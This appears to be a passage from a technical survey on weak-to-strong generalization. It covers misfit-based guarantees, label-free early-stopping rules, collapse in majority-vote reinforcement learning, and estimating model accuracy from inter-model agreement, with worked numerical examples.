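If the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the misfit between the student and its weak labels is 3, the student's error is at most 2. The student's improvement over the supervisor is at least as large as the misfit, so a student that fits its labels less closely has a higher minimum improvement.

The proof is geometric. It treats the functions the student could learn as points on a flat sheet, one of which is the correct function. The supervisor's function lies above the sheet, and training moves the student to the point on the sheet nearest to it, which is directly below. The supervisor, the student and the correct function then form a right triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function equals the sum of the squared distances from the supervisor to the student and from the student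 to the correct function. If the set of functions is curved but convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in it is also in it, the angle at the student is at least a right angle, so the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is at least that sum.

The picture depends on four assumptions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, as they do when training adjusts only a final linear layer.
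- The correct function is one of them.
- Training finds the function in the set that fits the weak labels best.

Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds, with extra error terms, when the last two assumptions are slightly violated. Because of the last assumption, the theorem covers only the student with the smallest misfit within a set of functions, so it gives no reason to prefer a worse-fitting checkpoint from the same run. An untrained student would also have a large misfit. The theorem supports preferring the student with the larger misfit only when comparing fully trained students whose sets of functions differ, and only if each set contains the correct function.

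Yes-or-no questions make the risk easy to see. A student gains on its supervisor by correcting errors and loses by making new ones, while both count as disagreement:

gain in accuracy = corrections − new mistakes

disagreement = corrections + new mistakes

So the gain equals the disagreement minus twice the new mistakes. Selecting for disagreement amounts to assuming that new mistakes are rare, or at least about equally common in all candidates. Add a candidate C to the earlier example, right on 70% of the questions the supervisor gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. As percentages of all questions:

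| Candidate | Corrections | New mistakes | Disagreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 7% | 25% | 81% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 73.2% |
| C | 9% | 21% | 30% | 58% |

Selecting for agreement picks B, and selecting for disagreement picks C, which is 12 points worse than the supervisor.

Charikar and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they swapped their models' roles, so that the model with better internal features supervised the one with worse features. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. Something similar happened without a swap when they gave both models much less pretraining data. The larger model, still the student, learned worse features than the smaller one, and its misfit again matched its loss of accuracy. A given misfit can therefore mean that the student gained or lost accuracy, depending on which model is better at the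 task.

They also tried using misfit to select a student. They had eight supervisors of different sizes label data on the properties of molecules, trained a student on each set of labels, and picked the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. This was the best student on two of three datasets and the fourth best on the third, where its error was 5.00 and the best student's was 3.84. But choosing the student of the largest supervisor would have given the same result on the first two datasets and a better one on the third. The rule also requires true labels to measure the supervisor's error. If all the candidates have the same supervisor, that error is the same for each of them, so the rule picks the student with the largest misfit.

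Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to classification and measure the gain in cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. They still assume that the student can represent the correct function. Their misfit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and depends on their order. The theorem requires the student to minimize this divergence in the reverse of the usual order, so it does not cover ordinary training. A lower cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

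An exact formula for the missing quantity comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They drop the assumption that the student can represent the correct function. For a student that finds the best linear fit to the weak labels:

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (correct answer × the part of the weak label that the student did not fit)

Measuring the average requires true labels, while the misfit can be measured without them. If the student can represent the correct function, the average is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If the student has failed to fit something true in the weak labels, the average can be positive, which makes the gain smaller than the misfit and possibly negative. The average can also be negative, which makes the gain larger than the misfit. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the misfit is 1 and the gain is either −1 or 3, depending on the correct answers.

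## Deciding when to stop training without true labels

Held-out weak labels can often be used to choose a reasonable checkpoint, but they contain the same learnable errors as the training labels. Other stopping rules instead use measurements from training, such as the size of the updates or how often the model's answers change. They all depend on the student learning most of what is true before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

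### Why accuracy can peak

A pretrained student may already represent the difference between positive and negative film reviews. Training then only has to connect this knowledge to the answer "yes" or "no", which takes few steps. The supervisor's errors, such as taking sarcastic reviews literally, follow a different pattern that the student may take longer to learn.

A simple linear model illustrates the timing. Suppose the student's prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features, and it trains with squared error on unlimited weak labels. With small steps, gradient descent learns each independent pattern in the labels at its own speed. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with speed λ. Let the weak labels combine the true pattern, with size 1 and speed 1, and a pattern of errors, with size 0.5 and speed 0.05. Then:

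true error = (e^(−t))² + 0.25 × (1 − e^(−0.05t))²

The first term is the truth the student has not yet learned, and the second is the supervisor's error that it has already learned.

| Training time | Error against true labels | Error against weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.362 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.247 | 0.000 |

The supervisor's error is 0.25, so the student is far better than its supervisor at time 3 and almost identical to it at time 100. The error against weak labels falls throughout. Because the examples are unlimited, the error on held-out weak labels would fall in the same way and could never be used to tell when training should stop.

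Early stopping helps this much only because the two speeds differ. If the student learned the errors as fast as the truth, its lowest possible error would be 0.20. The best time to stop also depends on the size of the errors. In this model, how fast the student learns each pattern depends only on the features, so unlabeled examples are enough to calculate it, but true labels are needed to know which patterns are errors.

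Medvedev and colleagues (2025) study networks whose hidden features are random and fixed, so training adjusts only a linear output layer. The supervisor and student have different numbers of features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* points out that early stopping is essential in this setting because the student, like the one in the example above, trains on the whole distribution of weakly labeled data rather than a finite sample.

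### When the student also learns its features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* covers finite data and a student that learns its own features. In its artificial data, each example contains random noise and two useful signals, each easy or hard. An easy signal always points the same way for a given class. A hard signal can appear with a plus or a minus sign, so a linear supervisor cannot use it. The supervisor correctly labels nearly all examples that contain an easy signal, but does no better than chance on those with only hard signals. The student learns the hard signals from correctly labeled examples that contain one signal of each kind.

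With abundant data, the theorem guarantees a good stopping time that is at most proportional to:

m / (η × (2p + q) × strength²)

Here m is the number of filters (feature detectors) in each half of the student's hidden layer, η is the learning rate, p is the share of examples with only easy signals, q is the share with both kinds, and "strength" is the size of the easy signal. A practitioner knows m and η, but not the other quantities, which describe the clues the supervisor can use, or the constant of proportionality, which the theorem does not give. Still, because halving the learning rate doubles the bound, copying a number of steps from another experiment is risky.

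At this stopping time, the student fits the correct training labels and contradicts the wrong ones, so the fraction of all training labels it agrees with equals the supervisor's accuracy. That suggests stopping when agreement reaches an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy, but this condition is necessary, not sufficient. A student that agrees with a 70% accurate supervisor on 70% of the questions may still be contradicting many of the supervisor's correct answers.

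The theorem does not cover later training. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, the student became almost perfect and then got worse with more training. The proposed explanation is that examples the student already fits produce small gradients. Once it fits the correctly labeled examples, the wrongly labeled ones dominate the updates, and it starts to forget the hard signals. Experiments support this intuition, but it has not been proved.

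With less data, a student trained to the end on 2,000 examples still outperformed its supervisor, while one trained on 75 performed close to its supervisor's level. With this little data, the student fits wrong labels mainly by memorizing the noise in individual examples, which can leave the signals it has learned intact. Whether they stay intact depends on the amount of data, which a practitioner would know, and on two things they would not know: how often easy and hard signals occur together, and how strong the hard signals are relative to the noise.

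In a test on modified images of handwritten digits, every student trained for 300 epochs, but the number of weakly labeled examples varied. With 500 examples, the student was on average 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 examples and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Results varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the theory that the value of further training depends on the amount of data.

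### Rules that need no validation set

The simplest rule is to train for a short, fixed time. It relies on accuracy peaking at about the same point on the new task as on earlier ones. The timing doesn't have to be exact if the student learns the errors in the weak labels much more slowly than the truth. In the linear example, stopping anywhere between times 2 and 10 keeps the error below 0.04. But if the student learns the label errors quickly, even a short schedule can be too long. Burns and colleagues found that accuracy on chatbot preferences fell within one epoch.

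A second approach uses the gradients, which tell the training algorithm how to change each weight. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, propose stopping when the gradients are no larger than random variation in the data would produce. For each weight, they square the average gradient over the M training examples and divide it by its expected sampling variance. They then average over all D weights and stop when:

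(1/D) × sum over weights of [gradient² / (variance / M)] < 1

Suppose the gradient for one weight has a standard deviation of 2 across examples. With 400 examples, the standard error of its average is 2/√400 = 0.1. An average gradient of 0.05 is half a standard error and contributes 0.25 to the sum, which favors stopping.

The gradient rule did well when data was scarce. When 60 of the 200 training examples in a breast cancer dataset were held out for validation, the validation loss kept falling after the test loss had started to rise. The gradient rule stopped at an acceptable point and, because it left all 200 examples available for training, reached a lower test loss than any checkpoint trained on the other 140. On handwritten digits, it matched or beat validation-based stopping when training used small batches, but stopped somewhat early when every step used the full dataset.

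Mahsereci and colleagues point out that their rule assumes training passes through a better model before reaching the best fit. When they chose starting weights from which the model could not overfit, the rule stopped training too soon. They did not test the rule on corrupted labels. A supervisor's systematic errors pose a different problem because they recur in new samples, so the gradient toward them is not sampling noise. More weak labels make this problem worse. With 40,000 examples instead of 400, the same gradient of 0.05 is five standard errors and contributes 25 to the sum, so training continues toward imitating the supervisor.

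Comparing two training runs can also show when to stop. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Dehghani (2022), in *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion*, train two copies of a model from different random starting weights. They measure the cosine distance between the copies' weights, which is 1 when the weights point in unrelated directions and 0 when they point the same way. The distance falls quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the slowdown as the point where both copies have learned the general pattern and begin to fit the peculiarities of the same training set, and they stop once the distance is below 0.2.

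This works directly for linear models with more weights than training examples. In deeper networks, the last layers of the two copies take different hidden features as input, so their weights are not comparable. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore calculate which last-layer weights would reproduce the second copy's predictions from the first copy's features, and compare those with the first copy's actual last-layer weights.

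They tested the method on image datasets after replacing half the labels with random ones. The table gives test accuracy averaged over several model sizes and learning rates.

| Dataset and model | Parallel runs | Cross-validation | Gradient rule | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 93.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, two layers | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 43.1% | 39.6% | 37.9% | 44.6% |
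| CIFAR-10, two layers | 44.5% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 45.1% |

The selection gap of the parallel runs was only 0.6 to 1.5 points. But the 0.2 threshold has no theoretical basis. It comes from observing what worked on these datasets and two others, so their test labels may have influenced it. The method also ran into numerical problems in some networks with four or more layers. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest using it for linear probes on pretrained models, which would fit some weak-to-strong experiments.

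The random labels in these tests did not depend on the image, but two students can learn the same errors from a weak supervisor. A shrinking distance between the students would then not show whether they are converging on the truth or on their supervisor's mistakes. The gradient and parallel-run rules predate weak-to-strong training, so their original tests provide little evidence about this problem.

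A fourth approach is to track how the model's predictions change during training. Label Wave, a 2024 method for noisy labels, does this. It needs neither a second model nor held-out labels, but it assumes that the changes show when the model moves from learning the main pattern to fitting wrong labels. Recent work on reinforcement learning gives some evidence about such signals when a model's errors are systematic.

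### Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

In reinforcement learning for math problems, a language model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers normally reward a solution if its final answer matches a known correct answer. Without known answers, they can reward each solution that matches the model's own most common answer, or reward the model for being confident.

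This is a useful test for stopping rules because the model's wrong majority answers depend on the problem, unlike random labels. Unlike weak-to-strong training, it has no weaker model, and the labels change as the model trains.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 math problems. One run based its reward on true answers and another on majority votes. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote run at first matched or exceeded the true-answer run. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

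They explain this as sharpening: training amplifies whatever answer the model already prefers. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the ideal update is:

new p = p × c / (p × c + 1 − p)

The factor c is greater than 1, and is larger when training holds the model less closely to its previous behavior. With c = 2, a majority answer with a probability of 40% rises to 57% and then to 73%. A real training step moves the probability only part of the way. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong, so the reward does not show whether the model is improving or growing more confident in a mistake.

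The majority-vote reward can rise in a healthy run as well as in one that is about to collapse, so a rise is not a warning sign. A model that learns to solve problems also becomes more consistent. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a Qwen3-4B-Base run trained on true answers reached a majority-vote reward close to that of the run trained on majority votes.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of solutions per problem and strength of regularization. Performance eventually declined under nearly all settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Five kinds of internal reward failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text. Performance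 declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, a measure of confidence.

The time of collapse also varied greatly between models. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. At these points the internal reward had become almost entirely wrong, so the best stopping points would have come earlier. A schedule of 100 steps would have been far too long for three of the models.

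### Warning signs before a collapse

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai et al., 2026) tracks the flip rate, which is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next and can be measured without true answers. In the paper's experiments with three models, the flip rate typically rose early and then fell as the model settled on its answers, before accuracy visibly dropped.

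Of 500 math problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at some during training and never learned to solve others. On these problems, the correct answer still won the vote about 58% of the time early in training, but almost never did by the final third. The useful time to intervene was therefore while the answers were still changing, since the model rarely recovered after settling on a wrong one.

But a falling flip rate also occurs when a model settles on correct answers. Lin and colleagues try to separate the two cases by checking whether a problem's majority answer changed often earlier. They treat a once-contested answer that later became dominant as risky. The heuristic is reasonable, but a model can also settle on the right answer after some uncertainty.

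The method uses these signals to reduce the weight of some updates and skip others, not to stop training. Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, average accuracy over four sets of math problems rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. These results suggest that the flip rate contains useful information, but they do not show that stopping at a particular flip rate would find the best checkpoint. The method also requires setting several thresholds and weights.

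A single stopping point may also be too crude. On the same 500 problems, ordinary majority-vote training raised the Llama model's overall accuracy from 43.9% to 52.1%, yet Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as newly learned. Most of the gain came from answering more consistently on problems the model could already solve. Even someone with true labels could miss the damage by looking only at average accuracy.

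Another possible sign that training should stop is that the model starts giving the same answer to different problems. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) explains how this can happen when problems share parameters. In a simplified model, training strengthens the answer already favored for each problem, while a shared parameter pushes all problems toward one answer. With N training problems, each gets only 1/N of the updates, but the shared parameter is updated every time, so a larger N gives a small shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers become firm. In simulations with two possible answers, the reward rose to 0.999 in the runs that collapsed to a single answer, while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

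Checking for identical answers, or tracking the overall mix of answers, would catch that failure but miss a similar one. Ding trained a small network to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum, and added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common. The network no longer gave one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers were confident and evenly split, but followed a pattern unrelated to the sums.

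Measurements taken before training were not reliable either. Ding used the initial network's confidence and the links between problems to predict collapse. The predictions fell on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases and ranked risky runs well, but they usually underestimated the risk. For one confident network, the measure of initial instability was zero to three decimal places, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Such errors occurred partly because the links between problems changed during training. Ding did not test pretrained language models, where those links are probably more complicated.

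### Stopping points that used labels

Some impressive results from training without true answers depend on using true answers to decide when to stop. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found that all their label-free methods eventually collapsed on the validation set. They therefore stopped each run that had improved on the initial model at its peak validation accuracy, which can only be measured with true answers.

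Their most successful reward simply penalized long solutions. It contains no information about whether an answer is correct, so it could not reveal when accuracy had peaked. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was:

| Model | Before training | Trained on true answers | Trained to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0% | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 47.4% | 44.7% |
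| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9% | 26.4% | Collapsed from the start |

The gains for the Qwen models are large enough that a somewhat worse stopping point might preserve much of them. The lead over training on true answers is only 0.5 points for the 8B model, so imperfect stopping could easily erase it. All solutions had to fit within about 4,000 tokens (word pieces), which may have favored a reward for brevity.

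The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose slightly and soon collapsed, so stopping a little late could have left it worse than before training. The Llama model never improved, so its best stopping point was before the first step. A stopping rule for real use would therefore also have to recognize when not to train at all, which Zhang and colleagues could see from the validation labels.

A measurement that He and colleagues describe as needing no labels also depends on them. They propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. They define collapse as the point where "reward accuracy" falls below 1%, which, according to their appendix, is the agreement between the model's internal rewards and rewards based on true answers. Someone without those answers would need a different sign of collapse, which might change how the models compare.

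He and colleagues also found that the stopping point matters less when training on few problems. Over 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, training stayed stable even when the initial majority answer was wrong on almost all of them, and accuracy on other competition problems still improved. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems, the model changes its answers to those problems without changing its general behavior much.

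Limiting the number of problems requires no labels, but the safe number was chosen by tracking true rewards for one small model. In Ding's simplified model, the critical number depends on the initial confidence of the model being trained and on how strongly the training problems are linked. A limit of 128 problems might therefore be too high or unnecessarily low for another model.

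## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A single student's behavior during training gives little indication of whether it is settling on right or wrong answers, but comparing several models can reveal more. If models make their mistakes independently, they seldom make the same one, so a model that often agrees with the others is probably accurate. In 1979, Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a statistical method that estimates the correct answers and each observer's reliability together, without ground-truth labels.

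### Three models and no labels

The calculation is simplest for yes-or-no questions where half the correct answers are "yes". Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Assume that each model errs equally often on both kinds of question and that, given the correct answer, one model's mistakes are independent of another's. For a model with accuracy a, define:

b = 2a − 1

A perfect model has b = 1 and a guessing model has b = 0. Measuring b directly requires true labels, but independence links it to something measurable without them:

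average of (model 1's answer × model 2's answer) = b₁ × b₂

The left side is the share of questions on which the two models agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 62% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 74%, and models 2 and 3 on 66%. The three averages are 0.24, 0.48 and 0.32. Multiplying the two that involve model 1 and dividing by the third leaves only b₁:

b₁² = (0.24 × 0.48) / 0.32 = 0.36

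So b₁ is 0.6 and model 1's accuracy is 80%. The same steps give b₂ = 0.4 and b₃ = 0.8, so models 2 and 3 have accuracies of 70% and 90%.

However, −0.6 is also a square root of 0.36. If all three values of b were negative, the models would agree exactly as often, but their accuracies would be 20%, 30% and 10%. Ruling this out takes an extra assumption, usually that most of the models beat chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language models that judge other models' answers. It picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote, which works only if the majority is usually right.

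### When two models share errors

With independent errors, models 1 and 2 would both be wrong on 6% of questions (0.2 × 0.3). Suppose they are both wrong on 12% instead, while each keeps the same accuracy and model 3's errors stay independent. Models 1 and 2 now agree on 74% of questions, so their average product rises from 0.24 to 0.48, and the estimates change:

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if models 1 and 2 share errors |
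|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 78% |

Someone using these estimates would pick model 1 over model 3, a selection gap of 10 points, and couldn't tell from the three agreement rates that the choice was wrong. A stronger overlap in errors can be detectable. For example, if model 2 made every mistake that model 1 makes, the estimate of b₁² would be 1.2, which is impossible. More models also help. Four models have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so errors shared by one pair will usually make the rates inconsistent.

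### A jury of language models

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested a version of Dawid and Skene's method on nine language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. An algorithm called expectation maximization estimated their reliability by repeating two steps:

1. Use the current reliabilities to calculate how likely each proposed answer is to be correct.
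2. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.

Once the reliabilities stop changing, they determine how much each model's vote counts:

weight = log[reliability × m / (1 − reliability)]

Here m is the number of different answers the models proposed, minus one. With four proposed answers, a model with 75% reliability gets a weight of about 2.2, one with 50% gets 1.1, and one with 25%, which is no better than guessing, gets 0.

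Rozza and colleagues compared these weights with equal weights and with weights based on each model's true accuracy. They estimated the weights on half the questions and scored the combined answers on the other half, over ten random splits:

| Weights | One answer per model | Spread of eight sampled answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| From true labels | 73.0% | 76.2% |
| From agreement alone | 72.3% | 76.9% |

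Weights from agreement worked about as well as weights from true labels, and the difference between 76.9% and 76.2% was not statistically significant after allowing for variation in the fitted weights. The best single model scored 75.0%. Beating it required the eight samples, and most of the gain came from the GSM8K math problems, where that model was comparatively weak.

This is encouraging for combining models, but choosing one is a different task, because a weighted vote can work well even with rough weights. Rozza and colleagues caution that their estimated reliabilities need not equal true accuracies. The method was also far too confident, giving its chosen answers an average probability of about 99% when only 76.9% were right. Treating shared errors as independent evidence would produce such overconfidence, and the models did agree on wrong answers more often than independence predicts.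 An extension that allowed for shared errors slightly lowered accuracy.

Rozza and colleagues also prove that with three or more possible answers, agreement can determine the reliabilities even if every model does worse than chance. The proof requires independent errors and wrong answers spread evenly over the alternatives. Real models often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

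### How much the errors of language models overlap

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The overlap was even greater among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies, so using better models or models from several developers may not make the errors independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of different small models had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of outliers, and models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than other models.

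Some of this overlap may arise because certain questions are hard. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges were wrong on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets, when far fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. It notes that differences in difficulty could cause this. Correlated errors bias the three-model estimates whatever their cause, including when hard questions make every model more likely to err.

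### Disagreement between two runs

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found a simpler estimate that allows the models to share some errors. They trained the same network twice with the same hyperparameters, changing only a source of randomness such as the seed, and counted how often the two copies disagreed on unlabeled images. The disagreement rate was close to each copy's error rate.

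There was no obvious reason to expect this. Two networks that are each wrong on 30% of images could disagree on none of them, if they make identical mistakes, or on up to 60%, if they never err on the same image. Yet averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 came out as follows:

| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
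| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match through calibration. Imagine training many copies and collecting all the yes-or-no questions on which a share q of them answer "yes". The copies are calibrated as a group if "yes" is correct on exactly a share q of those questions, for every value of q. Two copies picked at random then disagree with probability:

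q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

"Yes" is correct on a share q of the questions, and a share 1 − q of the copies get those wrong. "No" is correct on the remaining 1 − q, and a share q of the copies get those wrong. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. If 90% of copies say "yes", for example, both rates are 18%.

When calibration is imperfect, the calibration error sets an upper limit on the gap between disagreement and test error. But measuring calibration requires true labels, and with those labels one could measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular. In Kirsch and Gal's experiments with 25 networks, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more,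 and worse again on images from a different source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the estimate may work better in practice than the calibration argument can explain.

### Carrying accuracy over to new data

Sometimes true labels exist for a related dataset but not for the one of interest. Earlier research had found that when many models take both an original test and a test on somewhat different data, their two accuracies often fall along a straight line. Finding that line requires labels for the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks often fall along almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Their simplest method has four steps:

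1. Measure each model's accuracy on the original, labeled data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the original data and on the new data.
3. Fit a line that predicts agreement on the new data from agreement on the original data.
4. Use the same line to predict each model's accuracy on the new data.

They fit the line after applying a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 95% into 1.645. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the fitted line was:

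Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.870 × Φ⁻¹(original) − 0.239

For a model with 95% accuracy on the original images, this gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which converts back to 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the label-free prediction is less than one percentage point too high.

A refined version also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data. Its average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points across eight datasets where agreement followed a line. The previous method, which treats disagreement as the error rate, was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same datasets. On two other datasets, tissue images from other hospitals and wildlife photographs from other cameras, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely, and the refined version was off by about 5 points. Baek and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether agreement follows a line before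 trusting the accuracy estimates.

In theory, this check can fail. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studies simplified networks with a random, fixed first layer. It proves that disagreement follows an exact line when the networks have more features than training examples and train without regularization. With regularization, the line is only approximate, and two networks that share the same random features do not produce one. Even in the exact case, the lines for disagreement and error have the same slope but can have different intercepts, which would make the predictions wrong.

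Disagreement depends only on the models' answers, so if the correct answers to the same inputs change between datasets, accuracy changes but disagreement does not. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, disagreement followed a line on all three image datasets, including tissue images, while error showed no clear line on some of them. Someone without labels for the new data would have seen only the line for disagreement and trusted a bad estimate of accuracy.

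### Ranking candidates without estimating their accuracy

Accuracy estimates only need to rank the candidates correctly to be useful for choosing one. If every estimate is 15 points too high, the ranking is still correct. But an average error of 2 points may be too large to separate two candidates that are 1 point apart. The ranking alone is also not enough to determine whether the best student is better than its supervisor.

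Rankings based on agreement look very accurate when the models differ greatly. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and reasoning mode on reading eye charts. Agreement with the consensus correlated with accuracy at 0.998, but one combination was right 97% of the time and another only 43%. *CoEval* (2026) ranks 13 language models, from GPT-4o down to a model with 1 billion parameters. It gives more weight to judges that agree with the panel and to questions that separate the models, which raised the rank correlation with true accuracy from 0.88 to 0.95.

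Candidates from one hyperparameter search are usually much more alike. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between disagreement and test error was generally above 0.85 across all networks. It fell to around 0.6 when they looked separately at networks trained with and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). A tau of 0.6 means that disagreement put about 80% of pairs of networks in the right order.

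Agreement can still help remove failed runs. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) trained networks to discover the grammar of an artificial language. With identical data and settings, the share of grammatically valid analyses ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the seed. They kept the third of the runs that agreed most with the others, combined their analyses and trained a final model on the result, which reached 93% on average. This selection mainly helped the groups of runs that were initially weakest. It assumes that successful runs agree while failed runs fail in different ways. It also wasn't entirely label-free, because Kemal and Lieck knew the true scores when they decided how many runs to keep.

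### Students trained by one supervisor

Students trained on one supervisor's labels can share its errors, and an extreme example shows how badly this can mislead the three-model calculation. A supervisor is right on 70% of balanced yes-or-no questions. Three students give its answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and depart from it at random. A fourth student has learned the task properly and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the supervisor is. Applying the calculation to these students gives:

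| Student | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 90% of the supervisor's answers | 90% | 66% |
| Copies 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Copies 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Has learned the task | 66% | 90% |

The calculation ranks the best student last. It fits a hidden set of answers that would explain why the students agree, and here the supervisor's answers explain it perfectly, so the "accuracy" it reports is each student's agreement with the supervisor. Adding more students like these would not expose the problem, because all their agreement rates would still be consistent with independent errors. Assuming that most models beat chance does not help either, because all four students do.

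Real students usually copy only some of their supervisor's errors, so the estimates could be much better than this. If most candidates correct the same errors because they know the task from pretraining, their agreement will reflect the truth more than it reflects the supervisor's labels. But unlabeled data is not always enough to determine whether candidates agree because they corrected the supervisor's errors or because they copied them. Using several supervisors would make the students' errors less alike, though the overlap in errors among judges from different companies suggests that some shared errors would remain.

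Disagreement between runs has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues tested their networks on the same kind of labels they trained them on. Students are trained on weak labels, so disagreement between runs may estimate how often a student departs from held-out weak labels, which can be measured directly by comparing its answers with the supervisor's. Candidate B in the earlier example agreed with its supervisor on 91.2% of questions but was right on only 73.2%. If two runs with B's performance disagreed on about 9% of questions, their estimated accuracy would be about 91%.

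Agreement-on-the-line could be useful when people can check easy questions but not hard ones. They would measure each student's accuracy on the easy questions and use agreement between students to predict its accuracy on the hard ones. The students would have to differ enough, but they often start from the same pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) shows that the source of randomness matters in that case. Among finetuned copies of one model, starting each with a different random output layer worked best. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this gave predictions with an average relative error of 15%, compared with 37% when only the order of the training data differed and 36% when each copy trained on a different random subset. In those last two cases, the copies agreed too often on the new data. Combining finetuned language models from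 different families also worked well, but those models learned from true labels.

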